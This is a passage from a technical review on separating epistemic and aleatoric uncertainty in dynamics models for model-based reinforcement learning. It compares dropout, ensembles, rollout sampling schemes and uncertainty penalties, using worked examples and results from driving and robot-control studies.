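where hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j and vⱼ is the weight that connects it to the prediction. Each hⱼ is a straight line cut off at zero, so its square never curves downwards, and neither does the sum. The variance inside the gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges, although the gap is where the model knows least.

Deeper networks do not have this restriction, but adding a second hidden layer made little difference in tests by Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted dropout networks to 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the range. The dropout variance was nearly constant everywhere, whereas a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a slow but accurate method both showed much wider uncertainty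 in the gap and beyond the ends of the data.

The result was the same in two dimensions, where the training data surrounded a circular hole. The dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than outside it. All these networks were small and used a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, so the tests do not cover learned rates or models as large as the highway model.

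The highway model gives more encouraging evidence. Henaff and colleagues trained one policy without the uncertainty penalty and found that it exploited errors in the forward model, reaching states with low predicted cost but driving badly in the recorded traffic. Its average uncertainty cost was 1,081, compared with 0.4 for a policy trained with the penalty. Disagreement between masks therefore rose when the policy went far outside the data. But some of this increase may have come from larger predicted values, given the scaling that Verdoja and Kyrki describe. This extreme case also does not show whether the penalty can detect a mildly unfamiliar state, such as a rare type of merge.

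The penalty needs unfamiliar states to score higher than familiar ones, but the overall scale of the scores does not matter. Henaff and colleagues' normalisation divides the uncertainty by its standard deviation on the training data, which cancels any constant factor due to the dropout rate or the network's size. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers some support for dropout's ranking, though for image classification. Dropout scores had a high rank correlation with an approximate ensemble-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, but only a moderate linear correlation.

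The scale does matter for a claim such as "a third of the variance is epistemic". Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies p/(1 − p) by 2.25. If the epistemic part in the earlier two-output example grew by the same factor, its share of the trace would rise from 33% to 53% without any change in the data.

### Wider networks

In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, the variance across masks falls as 1/H, so it approaches zero as the network gets wider. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks and tests it on a network with a single hidden layer, a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1,000 training examples. The variance fell roughly as the width to the power −0.7, so a network ten times as wide had about a fifth of the variance. The same happened on test data. A larger model trained on the same recordings could therefore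 appear less uncertain only because it is larger.

A higher dropout rate can offset only part of this effect, since going from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies p/(1 − p) by nine. In *Deep Insights*, Gal nevertheless advises using large networks with high dropout rates, because they seemed to give larger uncertainty far from the data. The two findings are compatible because the width experiment drew its test data from the same distribution as the training data, so it did not measure uncertainty far from the training data.

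### Fitting one mode of the posterior

Every dropout mask modifies the same trained set of weights, but very different sets of weights may fit the recordings equally well. In that case, the posterior over weights has several separate peaks, or modes. Variational training, which includes dropout in its Bayesian interpretation, tends to find one mode and miss the others.

The reason lies in the direction of the KL divergence. Variational training minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which becomes very large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Leaving out a mode costs much less. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two groups of networks, one predicting a sideways shift close to 0 metres and the other close to 4, with a variance of 0.01 within each group. If q is a normal distribution over the prediction, it has two obvious options:

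| Approximation | KL(q ‖ posterior) | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one group only | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Cover both groups | about 78 | 4.01 |

The true epistemic variance is 4.01, but training strongly favours the approximation with a variance of 0.01. Minimising the opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), gives the wide distribution and the correct variance, because it penalises q for assigning low probability to anything plausible under the posterior.

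Depeweg and colleagues used α-divergences, which connect these two cases, with the variational objective at α = 0 and the opposite objective at α = 1. This may explain why their split resembled the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference only at α = 1. The wide distribution is also flawed, because it puts much of its probability near 2 metres, which neither group of networks predicts.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites the same problem to explain why Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in benchmarks. Henaff and colleagues also recognised that variational methods can understate uncertainty by fitting a single mode, but accepted this because of the memory α-divergences need. That memory requirement is not a reason to avoid ensembles, because their members can be trained one at a time.

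### Ensembles in place of masks

The same formula applies to an ensemble, where each θ is a separately trained network instead of a masked version of one network. The program still averages over z within each network before comparing them. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which trains ten networks with the same architecture but different random seeds for the initial weights and the order of the training data. Its variance formula divides by ten instead of nine, so on average it understates the variance between networks by 10%.

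The main drawback is the cost of training. *neuralGAM* (2025) compares 150 dropout masks with ten ensemble members, where T is the time to train one network and P is the time for one set of predictions:

| Method | Total time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 150 masks | T + 150P | 1 network |
| Ensemble, 10 members | 10T + 10P | 10 networks |

Dropout takes less compute than an ensemble when training the model takes much longer than prediction. Prediction takes a larger share of the compute during policy training, because the program evaluates the forward model at every step of every rollout. Both methods need one evaluation per network or mask, but the ensemble also requires training and storing the extra networks.

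Most of the direct comparisons favour ensembles. In Djupskås and colleagues' tests, combining dropout networks trained from different random starts restored much of the missing uncertainty in the gap. Ensembles without dropout matched the shape of the Bayesian references more closely still. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises several earlier comparisons. In one, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found that ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than dropout and two other methods of randomising a network. Another, on turbulence modelling, found that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates were smoother and more reasonable than dropout's. *VOLTA* also describes HyperDM, which trains one network to generate the weights of many others. HyperDM predicted about as accurately as a conventional ensemble and took much less time to train.

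But ensembles also fail the one-weight test. The squared error of a linear model with one weight has a single minimum, so all the members reach the same weight whatever their starting points. After one data point, their disagreement is zero, but the exact variance is 0.5. The members of a neural network ensemble usually differ because neural networks have many good solutions, but nothing guarantees that they differ by the right amount.

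Osband and colleagues address this by giving each ensemble member its own source of variation. For each member, the program:

1. Adds random noise to the recorded outcomes, or resamples the data.
2. Draws a second network at random and keeps it fixed.
3. Trains the member so that the sum of the two networks fits the altered data.

Where data are plentiful, training corrects for each member's fixed network, and the members agree. Far from the data, the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this method draws exact samples from the posterior, so with enough members it reproduces the Bayesian column of the one-weight table.

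The fixed random networks also improved results on a task where an agent had to swing up and balance a pole. Of the methods tested, including an ordinary ensemble, only the ensemble with these networks earned any positive reward. The networks in that experiment predicted future reward instead of the next state, so the result is only indirect evidence about forward models.

If an ensemble replaced the masks in the highway model, Henaff and colleagues' single-sample penalty would be more likely to count noise as epistemic uncertainty, because separately trained networks are more likely than masks of one network to give z opposite effects. An ensemble therefore needs several latent samples per member and the bias correction described earlier. A small ensemble also gives an imprecise variance estimate for any one output, and adding members means training more networks.

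Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine dropout masks with an ensemble in a dynamics model for robot control. They found that drawing new masks for every prediction made the estimated uncertainty unstable and could raise it even where data were plentiful. Their program therefore draws a pool of five masks at the start of each episode and reuses it for both training and prediction. It trains five separate networks, and in most tasks each network predicts with four masks drawn from the pool. The method earned higher rewards than earlier model-based methods on simulated control tasks and on a robot arm. But Huang and colleagues also changed the training loss and stopped passing aleatoric noise from one predicted step to the next, so these results do not show how much combining masks and ensembles contributed.

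## How does the split change over many predicted steps?

A planner usually needs predictions for step 10 or step 50 of a rollout. Each step after the first uses the model's previous prediction as input, so early errors affect every later step and compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways to limit this compounding and concludes that none eliminates it.

Over a rollout, epistemic uncertainty can mean how much the networks' predictions of the next step differ at each state the rollout reaches. It can also mean how far apart their predictions end up when each network runs its own rollout from the start. These two quantities are equal after one step but can differ greatly after ten.

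### One-step disagreement and whole-rollout spread

Henaff and colleagues' penalty U measures one-step disagreement. After each step, the rollout continues from a single predicted state, so all the masks start the next step from that state and their earlier differences do not build up. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly continues each rollout from the average prediction of an ensemble and records the variance across members at each step, averaged over the state variables and the reward.

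Depeweg and colleagues measure the spread of whole rollouts. Each of their rollouts keeps one set of weights throughout, so differences between networks accumulate.

Depeweg and colleagues also relate their epistemic risk, the variance of the networks' average costs, to model bias. They define model bias as the squared difference between the expected costs in the real system and in the model, summed over the rollout. If the real system behaves like one network drawn from the approximate posterior, with the same weights at every step, the expected model bias equals the sum of the epistemic variances.

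*Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) describes a variant that takes less computation because it needs only one trajectory per ensemble member. Each member follows its own mean prediction without noise, and the program adds up the variance across members over all steps. This leaves out any effect of noise on a member's average path.

### Why a mask must stay fixed

Consider a car whose steering pulls to one side by an unknown distance θ at every step. Its sideways position is

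s_{t+1} = s_t + θ + z_t,

where each z_t is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The networks differ only in their value of θ, which has variance Var(θ) across networks. If each rollout keeps one network throughout, the position after T steps is

s_T = s_0 + Tθ + z_0 + … + z_{T−1}.

Within one network, θ is a constant, so the average position is s_0 + Tθ and the variance around it is T·σ². Across networks, the average positions have variance T²·Var(θ). The law of total variance then gives

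Var(s_T) = T²·Var(θ) + T·σ².

If the program draws a new network at every step, the single term Tθ becomes a sum of T independent draws. Some pull left and others right, so they partly cancel:

Var(s_T) = T·Var(θ) + T·σ².

The table uses Var(θ) = 0.01 and σ² = 0.09, in square metres:

| Steps | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part, θ fixed | Epistemic share, θ fixed | Epistemic part, θ redrawn | Epistemic share, θ redrawn |
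|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 53% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 9 | 100 | 92% | 1 | 10% |

The two schemes agree exactly after one step, so a one-step test cannot distinguish them. After ten steps, redrawing θ makes the epistemic part a tenth of its correct size. Fixing θ is correct because the car has one steering system. If it pulls left on the first step, it will also pull left on the tenth. Redrawing θ simulates a car whose steering fault changes at random at every step, which treats ignorance about the car as noise.

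Standard dropout layers draw a new mask every time the network runs, so a simple rollout loop redraws θ at every step. To measure uncertainty over a whole rollout, the program has to store each rollout's mask and reuse it at every step.

Adding up one-step disagreement has the same problem as redrawing, since ten steps at 0.01 each give 0.1. The drift would disappear altogether from Henaff and colleagues' penalty, because the disagreement is 0.01 in every state and the program subtracts the average for that rollout step. This is acceptable for a penalty meant to detect unfamiliar states, but a planner cannot use it to estimate how far off the predicted position may be.

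Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) use almost the same example in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Their system is x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ + w_k, where w_k is noise. The factor 0.95 pulls the state back towards zero, so the spread eventually levels off. The variance due to θ approaches 400·Var(θ) if θ is fixed, but only about 10·Var(θ) if θ is redrawn independently at every step. In 20,000 simulated trajectories, the spread was much narrower when θ was redrawn. Hewing and colleagues point out that established prediction methods for Gaussian processes often implicitly assume this independence, and warn that the assumption could cause failures in safety-critical applications.

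Redrawing does little harm if the model's errors at nearby states are unrelated, because a moving car then meets a new error at each step and these errors partly cancel. A fixed network correctly handles both related and unrelated errors as long as the collection of networks is realistic, because each network specifies one error for every state. With a Gaussian process, exact simulation must condition each step on all the earlier ones, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. A dropout network with a fixed mask avoids this computation because it is already a single function.

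### TS1 and TS∞

Chua, Calandra and colleagues named the two sampling schemes TS1 and TS∞ in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). Their planner, PETS, simulates 20 copies of the current state, called particles, using an ensemble of five networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance and is trained on a different random resample of the data. TS1 assigns each particle a randomly chosen network at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole rollout.

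Chua and colleagues say an advantage of TS∞ is that it can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average variance within groups of particles that share a network, and the epistemic part is the variance of the groups' means. Under TS1, every particle passes through a mixture of networks, so the particles can't be grouped this way.

If the 20 particles are divided evenly, each network has four, and the plain epistemic estimate includes a quarter of the aleatoric part. In the drift example, the estimate would average 1.0 + 0.9/4 = 1.225 after ten steps. This excess did not affect PETS, which plans using the average reward over all particles and does not use the split. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of model affected performance on four control tasks more than the method of propagating uncertainty did.

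Redrawing at every step can even be better for training a policy. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) compares six ways of simulating trajectories with an ensemble, including keeping one network for a whole episode. Picking a random network at every step was the most robust across environments. A policy trained on one network's rollouts can learn to exploit that network's errors, and switching networks at every step makes this harder. But the experiment compares the resulting policies, and a scheme can produce good policies while understating the uncertainty of its forecasts. A program could reasonably redraw masks at every step during policy training and keep them fixed over each trajectory when it reports uncertainty.

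Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) combine the two measures in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They use the same ensemble member throughout each rollout and stop the rollout when the ensemble's one-step disagreement exceeds a threshold. Their rollouts routinely last 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 benchmark datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading methods that penalise uncertainty or keep rollouts short, and it set new best results on seven.

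### How ignorance and noise become mixed

The noise is the same on every path in the drift example, but in traffic it depends on where the car is. A small early disagreement between networks can therefore determine how much noise enters a rollout later.

Suppose half the networks predict that our car will reach an onramp just ahead of another vehicle, and half predict that it will arrive just behind. In the first case, the other driver stays in lane. In the second, the driver is equally likely to stay or to move 4 metres sideways into our lane. The networks all predict the same driver behaviour for each position, and differ only in our car's arrival time. The predicted sideways shift has mean 0 and variance 0 in the first group, and mean 2 and variance 4 in the second. The epistemic part is the variance of the means, which is 1, and the aleatoric part is the average of the variances, which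 is 2. However, no network predicts a noise variance of 2, and if the arrival time were known, the noise variance would be either 0 or 4.

Networks that predict the same noise variance for every single step can still predict different variances over many steps. Suppose two networks have the form s_{t+1} = θs_t + z_t, where θ is 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other, the noise variance is again 0.09, and the rollout starts at zero. After one step, both have a variance of 0.09. After ten steps, the first has a variance of 0.42 and the second 2.45, because a factor below 1 damps earlier noise and a factor above 1 amplifies it. Both networks still predict an average position of zero, so the epistemic part is zero and the whole variance of 1.44, the average of the two, counts as aleatoric. The interaction term, which was zero after the first step, accounts for 20% of that variance.

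The whole-rollout measure can also understate model ignorance about rare states, because it averages each network's predictions over the noise before comparing networks. Suppose that 5% of rollouts reach an icy patch, where one network predicts that the car stops in time and another that it slides 4 metres further. Averaged over all rollouts, the predicted extra distances are 0 and 0.2 metres, so the epistemic variance is only 0.01 square metres. On the ice, the variance between the two predictions is 4 square metres. The one-step measure captures the full disagreement, but only if a rollout reaches the ice. A planner that must avoid rare accidents therefore needs the one-step measure as well, and enough rollouts to encounter the rare states.

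The mixing also affects training. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) warn that if the model still has large errors when it learns the noise, the noise estimate includes some of those errors, and the same ignorance is counted in both parts of the split. They first train an ensemble to predict whole trajectories, then repeatedly pick a member at random and train a second network, which has a latent variable, on the difference between the recorded trajectory and that member's forecast.

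In tests on a simulated pushing task and a simulated aircraft, the method's forecasts matched the distribution of recorded trajectories more closely than those of two models without this correction. However, the tests compare the combined forecast with the recordings, so they do not show that the second network learned only noise. The difference that network trains on also contains the chosen member's error.

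### Infoprop: removing disagreement from simulated data

Simulated trajectories used to train a policy should resemble real ones. The real car has a single value of θ, so its position after ten steps in the drift example has a variance of 0.9. Rollouts with fixed networks have a total variance of 1.9, which correctly includes the uncertainty about θ but is too large to imitate the real car. Redrawing the network at each step gives 1.0, which matches neither the real car's variance nor the correct total.

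Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Infoprop that removes the spread caused by disagreement. It needs an ensemble in which each member e outputs a mean μ_e and a noise covariance. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It runs all the members on the current state and action, and combines their outputs into one mean μ̄ and one noise covariance Σ̄, giving more weight to members that predict less noise.
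2. It estimates the epistemic covariance Σ_Δ as the average of (μ_e − μ̄)(μ_e − μ̄)ᵀ over the members.
3. It draws an ordinary prediction ŝ from a randomly chosen member, including noise.
4. It treats ŝ as a measurement of the state that the model would have predicted without disagreement, with a measurement error of covariance Σ_Δ. A Kalman filter weights such a measurement by K = Σ̄(Σ̄ + Σ_Δ)⁻¹.
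5. It forms a normal distribution for the next state with mean μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and covariance (I − K)Σ̄, where I is the identity matrix.
6. It computes the entropy of this distribution, which Frauenknecht and colleagues call the information loss. The rollout stops if the loss at this step exceeds a threshold λ₁, or if the total loss so far exceeds λ₂. Otherwise, the program draws the next state from the distribution and continues.

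In the first step of the drift example, Σ̄ is 0.09 and Σ_Δ is 0.01, so K is 0.9. Shrinking the prediction's deviation from the mean by 10% reduces its variance from 0.10 to 0.081. The new draw in step 6 adds 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, which brings the total to 0.09, the variance of the noise alone. Drawing directly from a normal distribution with mean μ̄ and covariance Σ̄ would give the next state the same distribution, but going through ŝ also provides the information loss. If all the members agree, ŝ determines the next state exactly, so no information is lost.

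The threshold λ₁ is the 99th percentile of the one-step losses on the recorded data, and λ₂ is 100 times the first percentile. A rollout can therefore last about 100 steps if the model stays as accurate as it is on its best-known states. The program sets the thresholds separately for each state variable and stops the rollout when any variable exceeds its own.

The information loss depends on both the predicted noise and the models' disagreement. For one output with aleatoric variance Vₐ and epistemic variance Vₑ, the variance in step 5 is VₐVₑ/(Vₐ + Vₑ), which never exceeds either one. The busy merge from the section on sampling has Vₐ = 4 and Vₑ = 0.25, which gives 0.24. The unfamiliar quiet road has Vₐ = 0.1 and Vₑ = 1, which gives 0.09. Infoprop therefore assigns a larger loss to the merge, although the epistemic variance is four times as large on the quiet road. In a nearly noiseless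 system, severe disagreement would produce barely more loss than moderate disagreement, unless the predicted noise also rose.

For states that pass the λ₁ threshold, Infoprop assumes that the model's average prediction has negligible bias and that its noise estimate is no lower than the true noise.

The assumption of negligible bias is hard to satisfy, because epistemic uncertainty is largely doubt about whether the average prediction is right. In the drift example, the true drift could easily be 0.1 metres per step above the ensemble's average, which is one standard deviation. After ten steps, the simulated cars would be centred 1 metre away from the real ones, and Infoprop would have removed the spread that showed such an error was possible. The λ₂ threshold limits how long the error can grow, but it cannot detect an error that all the members share. The assumption about noise is easier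 to satisfy because it permits overestimates. Becker and Neumann found that recurrent state space models overestimate their noise. Such a model would satisfy the assumption but produce trajectories that are too noisy.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support both assumptions with a simple random walk. They simulated 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with an ensemble of five very small networks. The simulated trajectories were slightly more spread out than the real ones and had no substantial bias.

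They then trained policies on Infoprop data for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five random seeds per experiment. They compared the results with those of two earlier methods. MBPO sets the rollout length by a fixed schedule, and MACURA stops a rollout when one-step uncertainty is too high.

- On the four main tasks, policies trained with Infoprop performed as well as or better than those trained with MACURA, and much better than those trained with MBPO.
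- On average, Infoprop's rollouts were considerably longer than those of both earlier methods on every task except one, a four-legged "ant".
- On the one-legged "hopper", Infoprop ran for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA. When all three could run for 100 steps, only Infoprop's trajectories stayed consistent with the recorded data over the whole length.

On a fifth task, a humanoid, performance became unstable late in training. The simulated data still matched the real data, so Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability to overfitting in the algorithm that learns from the simulated data. A further experiment on the hopper supports this explanation and shows that more accurate simulated data do not guarantee a better policy. A stricter λ₁ gave the most accurate data but made learning unstable. They fixed this by giving the policy-learning networks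 layer normalisation, a standard way of stabilising a network.

### When disagreement falls while the error grows

Stopping rules and penalties of this kind work only if disagreement rises when a rollout goes wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this condition does not hold in recurrent state space models, which predict a compact latent state instead of the next image.

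Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one with continuous and one with categorical latent states, on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Each task had five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting one million environment steps. They also trained a separate ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and measured disagreement with a divergence between the members' predicted distributions instead of a covariance.

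For each run, they simulated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. From the states in these rollouts, they chose the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They then ran ten more 50-step rollouts from each starting point. An added decoder translated the latent states into body positions, and a simulator carried out the same actions to find the true positions.

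From familiar starting points, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starting points, and the error kept growing. Rollouts that received a new image before each prediction stayed accurate from familiar starting points and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones. These rollouts used the same decoder, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the growing errors.

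The result for familiar starting points fits the drift example, since small errors can add up even if one-step disagreement never changes. The result for unfamiliar starting points is more worrying. Berger and colleagues attribute it to an attractor, meaning that the model's predictions move towards well-known latent states whether or not the real body does. Once the rollout reaches those states, the ensemble members agree about the next step from a situation that never occurred.

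The evidence for the attractor is weaker than that for the falling disagreement. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation rather than a definitive finding. For comparison, they used a similar cheetah task to examine an ensemble that predicts body positions directly. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its uncertainty was high, so the error was visible.

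Without new images, the models also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. A trained agent spends most of its time in states where it performs well, so a model that drifts towards familiar states also tends to drift towards high rewards. The combination of high predicted reward and low disagreement is dangerous because a planner will favour trajectories that have both.

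Using the same network throughout a rollout would not necessarily help. Suppose a car stays 10 metres outside its lane, but two networks have learned mostly from cars near the centre of a lane. At every step, one network multiplies the predicted distance by 0.4 and the other by 0.6. After one step, they predict 4 and 6 metres, with a variance of 1. After five steps, they predict about 0.1 and 0.8 metres, and the variance has fallen to about 0.11, although both are wrong by more than 9 metres. Berger and colleagues did not measure the spread of whole rollouts, but they suspect that the problem comes from how the model learns its latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve it.

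Whole-rollout uncertainty can also level off in other models. *HopCast* (2025), a study of calibration in multi-step prediction, reports that an ensemble's uncertainty tends to grow and then plateau, in some cases while the model is still overconfident.

The highway model may be less vulnerable, because it predicts images and positions directly. Its average uncertainty cost was very high for the policy trained without a penalty, so disagreement did not vanish in that case. But if disagreement returned to normal during a rollout, Henaff and colleagues' penalty would fall to zero, while a running total, like the one in Infoprop, would still include the early disagreement. A program should therefore judge a late prediction by the disagreement at every step up to and including that one.

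## What has the split been used for, and did it help?

Researchers have used the split to decide where a learner should collect data, which actions a policy should avoid because the model may be wrong, and how much random variation a planner should accept. To show that splitting helps, an experiment must include a control that uses the same model but treats the total uncertainty as a single quantity. Many published experiments instead compare a method that uses uncertainty with one that ignores it. That comparison can show that uncertainty estimates are useful, but a method that never separated the two parts might have done just as well.

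The evidence that splitting helps is strongest for data collection and weakest for uncertainty penalties in simulated robot tasks, where using total uncertainty has worked at least as well as using disagreement alone.

### Choosing where to collect data

A learner that can request new observations should avoid those that are pure noise. Total uncertainty is a poor guide because it is high both where data are sparse and where outcomes are random. Depeweg and colleagues tested this by choosing new data points by either epistemic or total uncertainty, using the same type of network in both cases as a control. They used the entropy version of the split, which measures epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and total uncertainty by total entropy.

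They ran the comparison on three small problems:

- **Varying noise.** The outcome follows a wavy curve, with noise that depends on the input. Most of the 750 training inputs lie near −4, 0 and 4, with few in between.
- **Two curves.** The outcome lies on one of the two crossing curves described earlier. The 750 training inputs become sparser towards the right.
- **Canoe.** A canoeist paddles on a turbulent river that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises towards the waterfall, but a canoe that goes over the edge returns to the start. The training data are 7,500 random moves. This is the only one of the three problems in which the network is a dynamics model.

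In each round, the program drew 50 candidate inputs at random, added the five with the highest score to the training data, and retrained the network from scratch. After 150 rounds, it had added 750 points. The table shows the average log-likelihood of separate test data over five repeats, where higher is better:

| Problem | Chosen by epistemic uncertainty | Chosen by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
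| Varying noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 |
| Two curves | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 |
| Canoe | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |

On the canoe problem, the gap of 0.61 means the network trained on data chosen by epistemic uncertainty gave a typical test outcome about 84% more probability density, compared with 14% more on the varying-noise problem. On the two-curves problem, the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Total and epistemic uncertainty both rise towards the right there, so the two criteria favour similar points. Splitting therefore helped when the noise and the missing data were in different places.

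The canoe problem also shows why counting nearby data points is not enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Data were scarcest in one corner of the river, but the uncertainty was highest in another, next to the waterfall. A small change in position there can send the canoe back to the start, so the network needs more data to learn what happens.

The experiment did not include random selection, so it is unclear whether choosing by total uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. It also did not test the variance version of the split, which can rank inputs differently. A learner that used epistemic variance would prefer the busy merge from the earlier example to the quiet lane, even though observing the merge reveals less.

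An agent that learns by acting faces the same choice when it decides where to explore. *Mind the Uncertainty*, by Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, describes a planner called RAZER that simulates many action sequences with an ensemble of five networks and picks those with the lowest cost. RAZER lowers the cost of sequences with high epistemic uncertainty and raises the cost of those with high aleatoric uncertainty.

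One test of the bonus used a simulated maze where a cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls and is safe but long. The lower one is shorter and has no walls. The middle one is the shortest, but random gusts of wind can blow the cube off. Without the bonus, the planner found a route over the lower bridge and explored little else, whereas with the bonus it visited much more of the maze.

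Vlastelica and colleagues argue that the bonus must exclude noise, or the agent could get stuck exploring the windy bridge. The reasoning is sound, but their control had no bonus, so the experiment did not test a bonus for total uncertainty.

RAZER's epistemic score also differs from the epistemic part of the law. If network k predicts a mean μ_k and a variance Σ_k, the score is

Var_k(μ_k) + Var_k(Σ_k).

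The second term, the variance of the predicted variances, does not appear in the law of total covariance, but it detects when the networks disagree about the noise. In the earlier example, where half the networks predict a shift of ±1 metre and half predict ±3 metres, the law's epistemic part is zero. The predicted variances are 1 and 9, so RAZER's second term is 16.

However, the two terms have different units, so the balance between the two kinds of disagreement depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance of the means by 10,000 and the variance of the variances by 100 million.

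Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that predict future reward directly, without a dynamics model. They compare choosing actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution with sampling from the aleatoric one. In their summary, agents using either dropout or ensembles learn more efficiently with epistemic sampling. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty, but they do not test sampling from both together.

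### Keeping a driving policy away from the model's errors

A policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Henaff and colleagues designed their uncertainty penalty to prevent this. They used 80% of the 5,596 recorded trajectories for training and tested the policies on cars from a separate 10%. In each test, the policy drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. Because they could not brake or swerve to avoid a collision, the task was probably harder than real driving.

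The policies minimised a cost for being too close to other cars, plus 0.2 times a cost for overlapping the lane markings. The penalised policies also minimised the disagreement between dropout masks. The main results for the learned policies are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Forward model | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | none | 100% | 209.4 m |
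| Uncertainty penalty | stochastic, with z-dropout | 74.8% | 171.2 m |
| Uncertainty penalty | stochastic | 71.8% | 166.8 m |
| Uncertainty penalty | deterministic | 69.1% | 162.4 m |
| Imitation of whole trajectories | deterministic | 63.7% | 157.4 m |
| Constant speed and direction | none | 16.2% | 87.3 m |
| Imitation of single actions | none | 7.3% | 73.8 m |
| No penalty | stochastic | 0% | 17.1 m |
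| No penalty | deterministic | 0% | 11.9 m |

Without the penalty, the learned policies never reached the end of the road and did worse than a car that neither steered nor changed speed. A separate comparison explains why:

| Policy (deterministic model without penalty, or penalised) | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 0% |
| With penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% |

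The unpenalised policy was the better driver by predicted cost alone, which was less than half that of the penalised policy. But its uncertainty cost, measured in standard deviations above the training average, was extreme. With the penalty's weight of 0.5, it would have incurred a penalty of about 540, while its predicted cost was only 0.08 lower.

Most of this improvement did not require the split. The deterministic model has no latent variable, so the variance across its masks is its total variance. Penalising that variance raised success from 0% to 69.1%.

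The split matters only for the stochastic model, where the shared latent sample keeps most of the noise out of the penalty. Henaff and colleagues did not test a penalty on the total variance, which would have been the right control. The rise from 69.1% to 74.8% is not a substitute for that control, because the stochastic model may also have given the policy better predictions to train on.

Imitating whole trajectories can also keep a policy near the data, without an uncertainty estimate. This method trains the policy so that the trajectory predicted by the model matches the recorded one. With the same deterministic model, it came within about five percentage points of the uncertainty penalty. But it can only copy the recorded drivers, while a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can pursue a different goal.

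*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) tests a planner instead of a trained policy in the same traffic environment. The planner uses an ensemble of stochastic models based on the highway model. It simulates many trajectories, averages the predicted reward over the ensemble, and gives more weight to actions from trajectories with high rewards. It outperformed the same planner with a deterministic model. This shows that modelling the noise helps, but the planner never calculates an epistemic or aleatoric part.

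Unlike the highway model, the planner keeps one latent sample for a whole trajectory, on the assumption that drivers do not change their style from moment to moment. The effects of a persistent style add up over a rollout, as do those of the steering fault in the previous section, but they count as noise.

Diehl and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version, which guards against model error by using only the trajectories from the ensemble member with the lowest total reward. It did worse in familiar traffic, where the model was already accurate, but seemed to help in unfamiliar traffic.

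### Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no chance to try actions and correct mistakes. Methods that use a dynamics model often replace the predicted reward r with

r − λu,

where u measures uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Much of the research uses a benchmark called D4RL, which includes recordings of simulated robots such as a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

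Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several choices of u. Three of them correspond roughly to the aleatoric part, the epistemic part and the total:

- the largest noise level predicted by any network in the ensemble,
- the largest distance between the mean predictions of any two networks,
- the total standard deviation, which is the square root of the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means.

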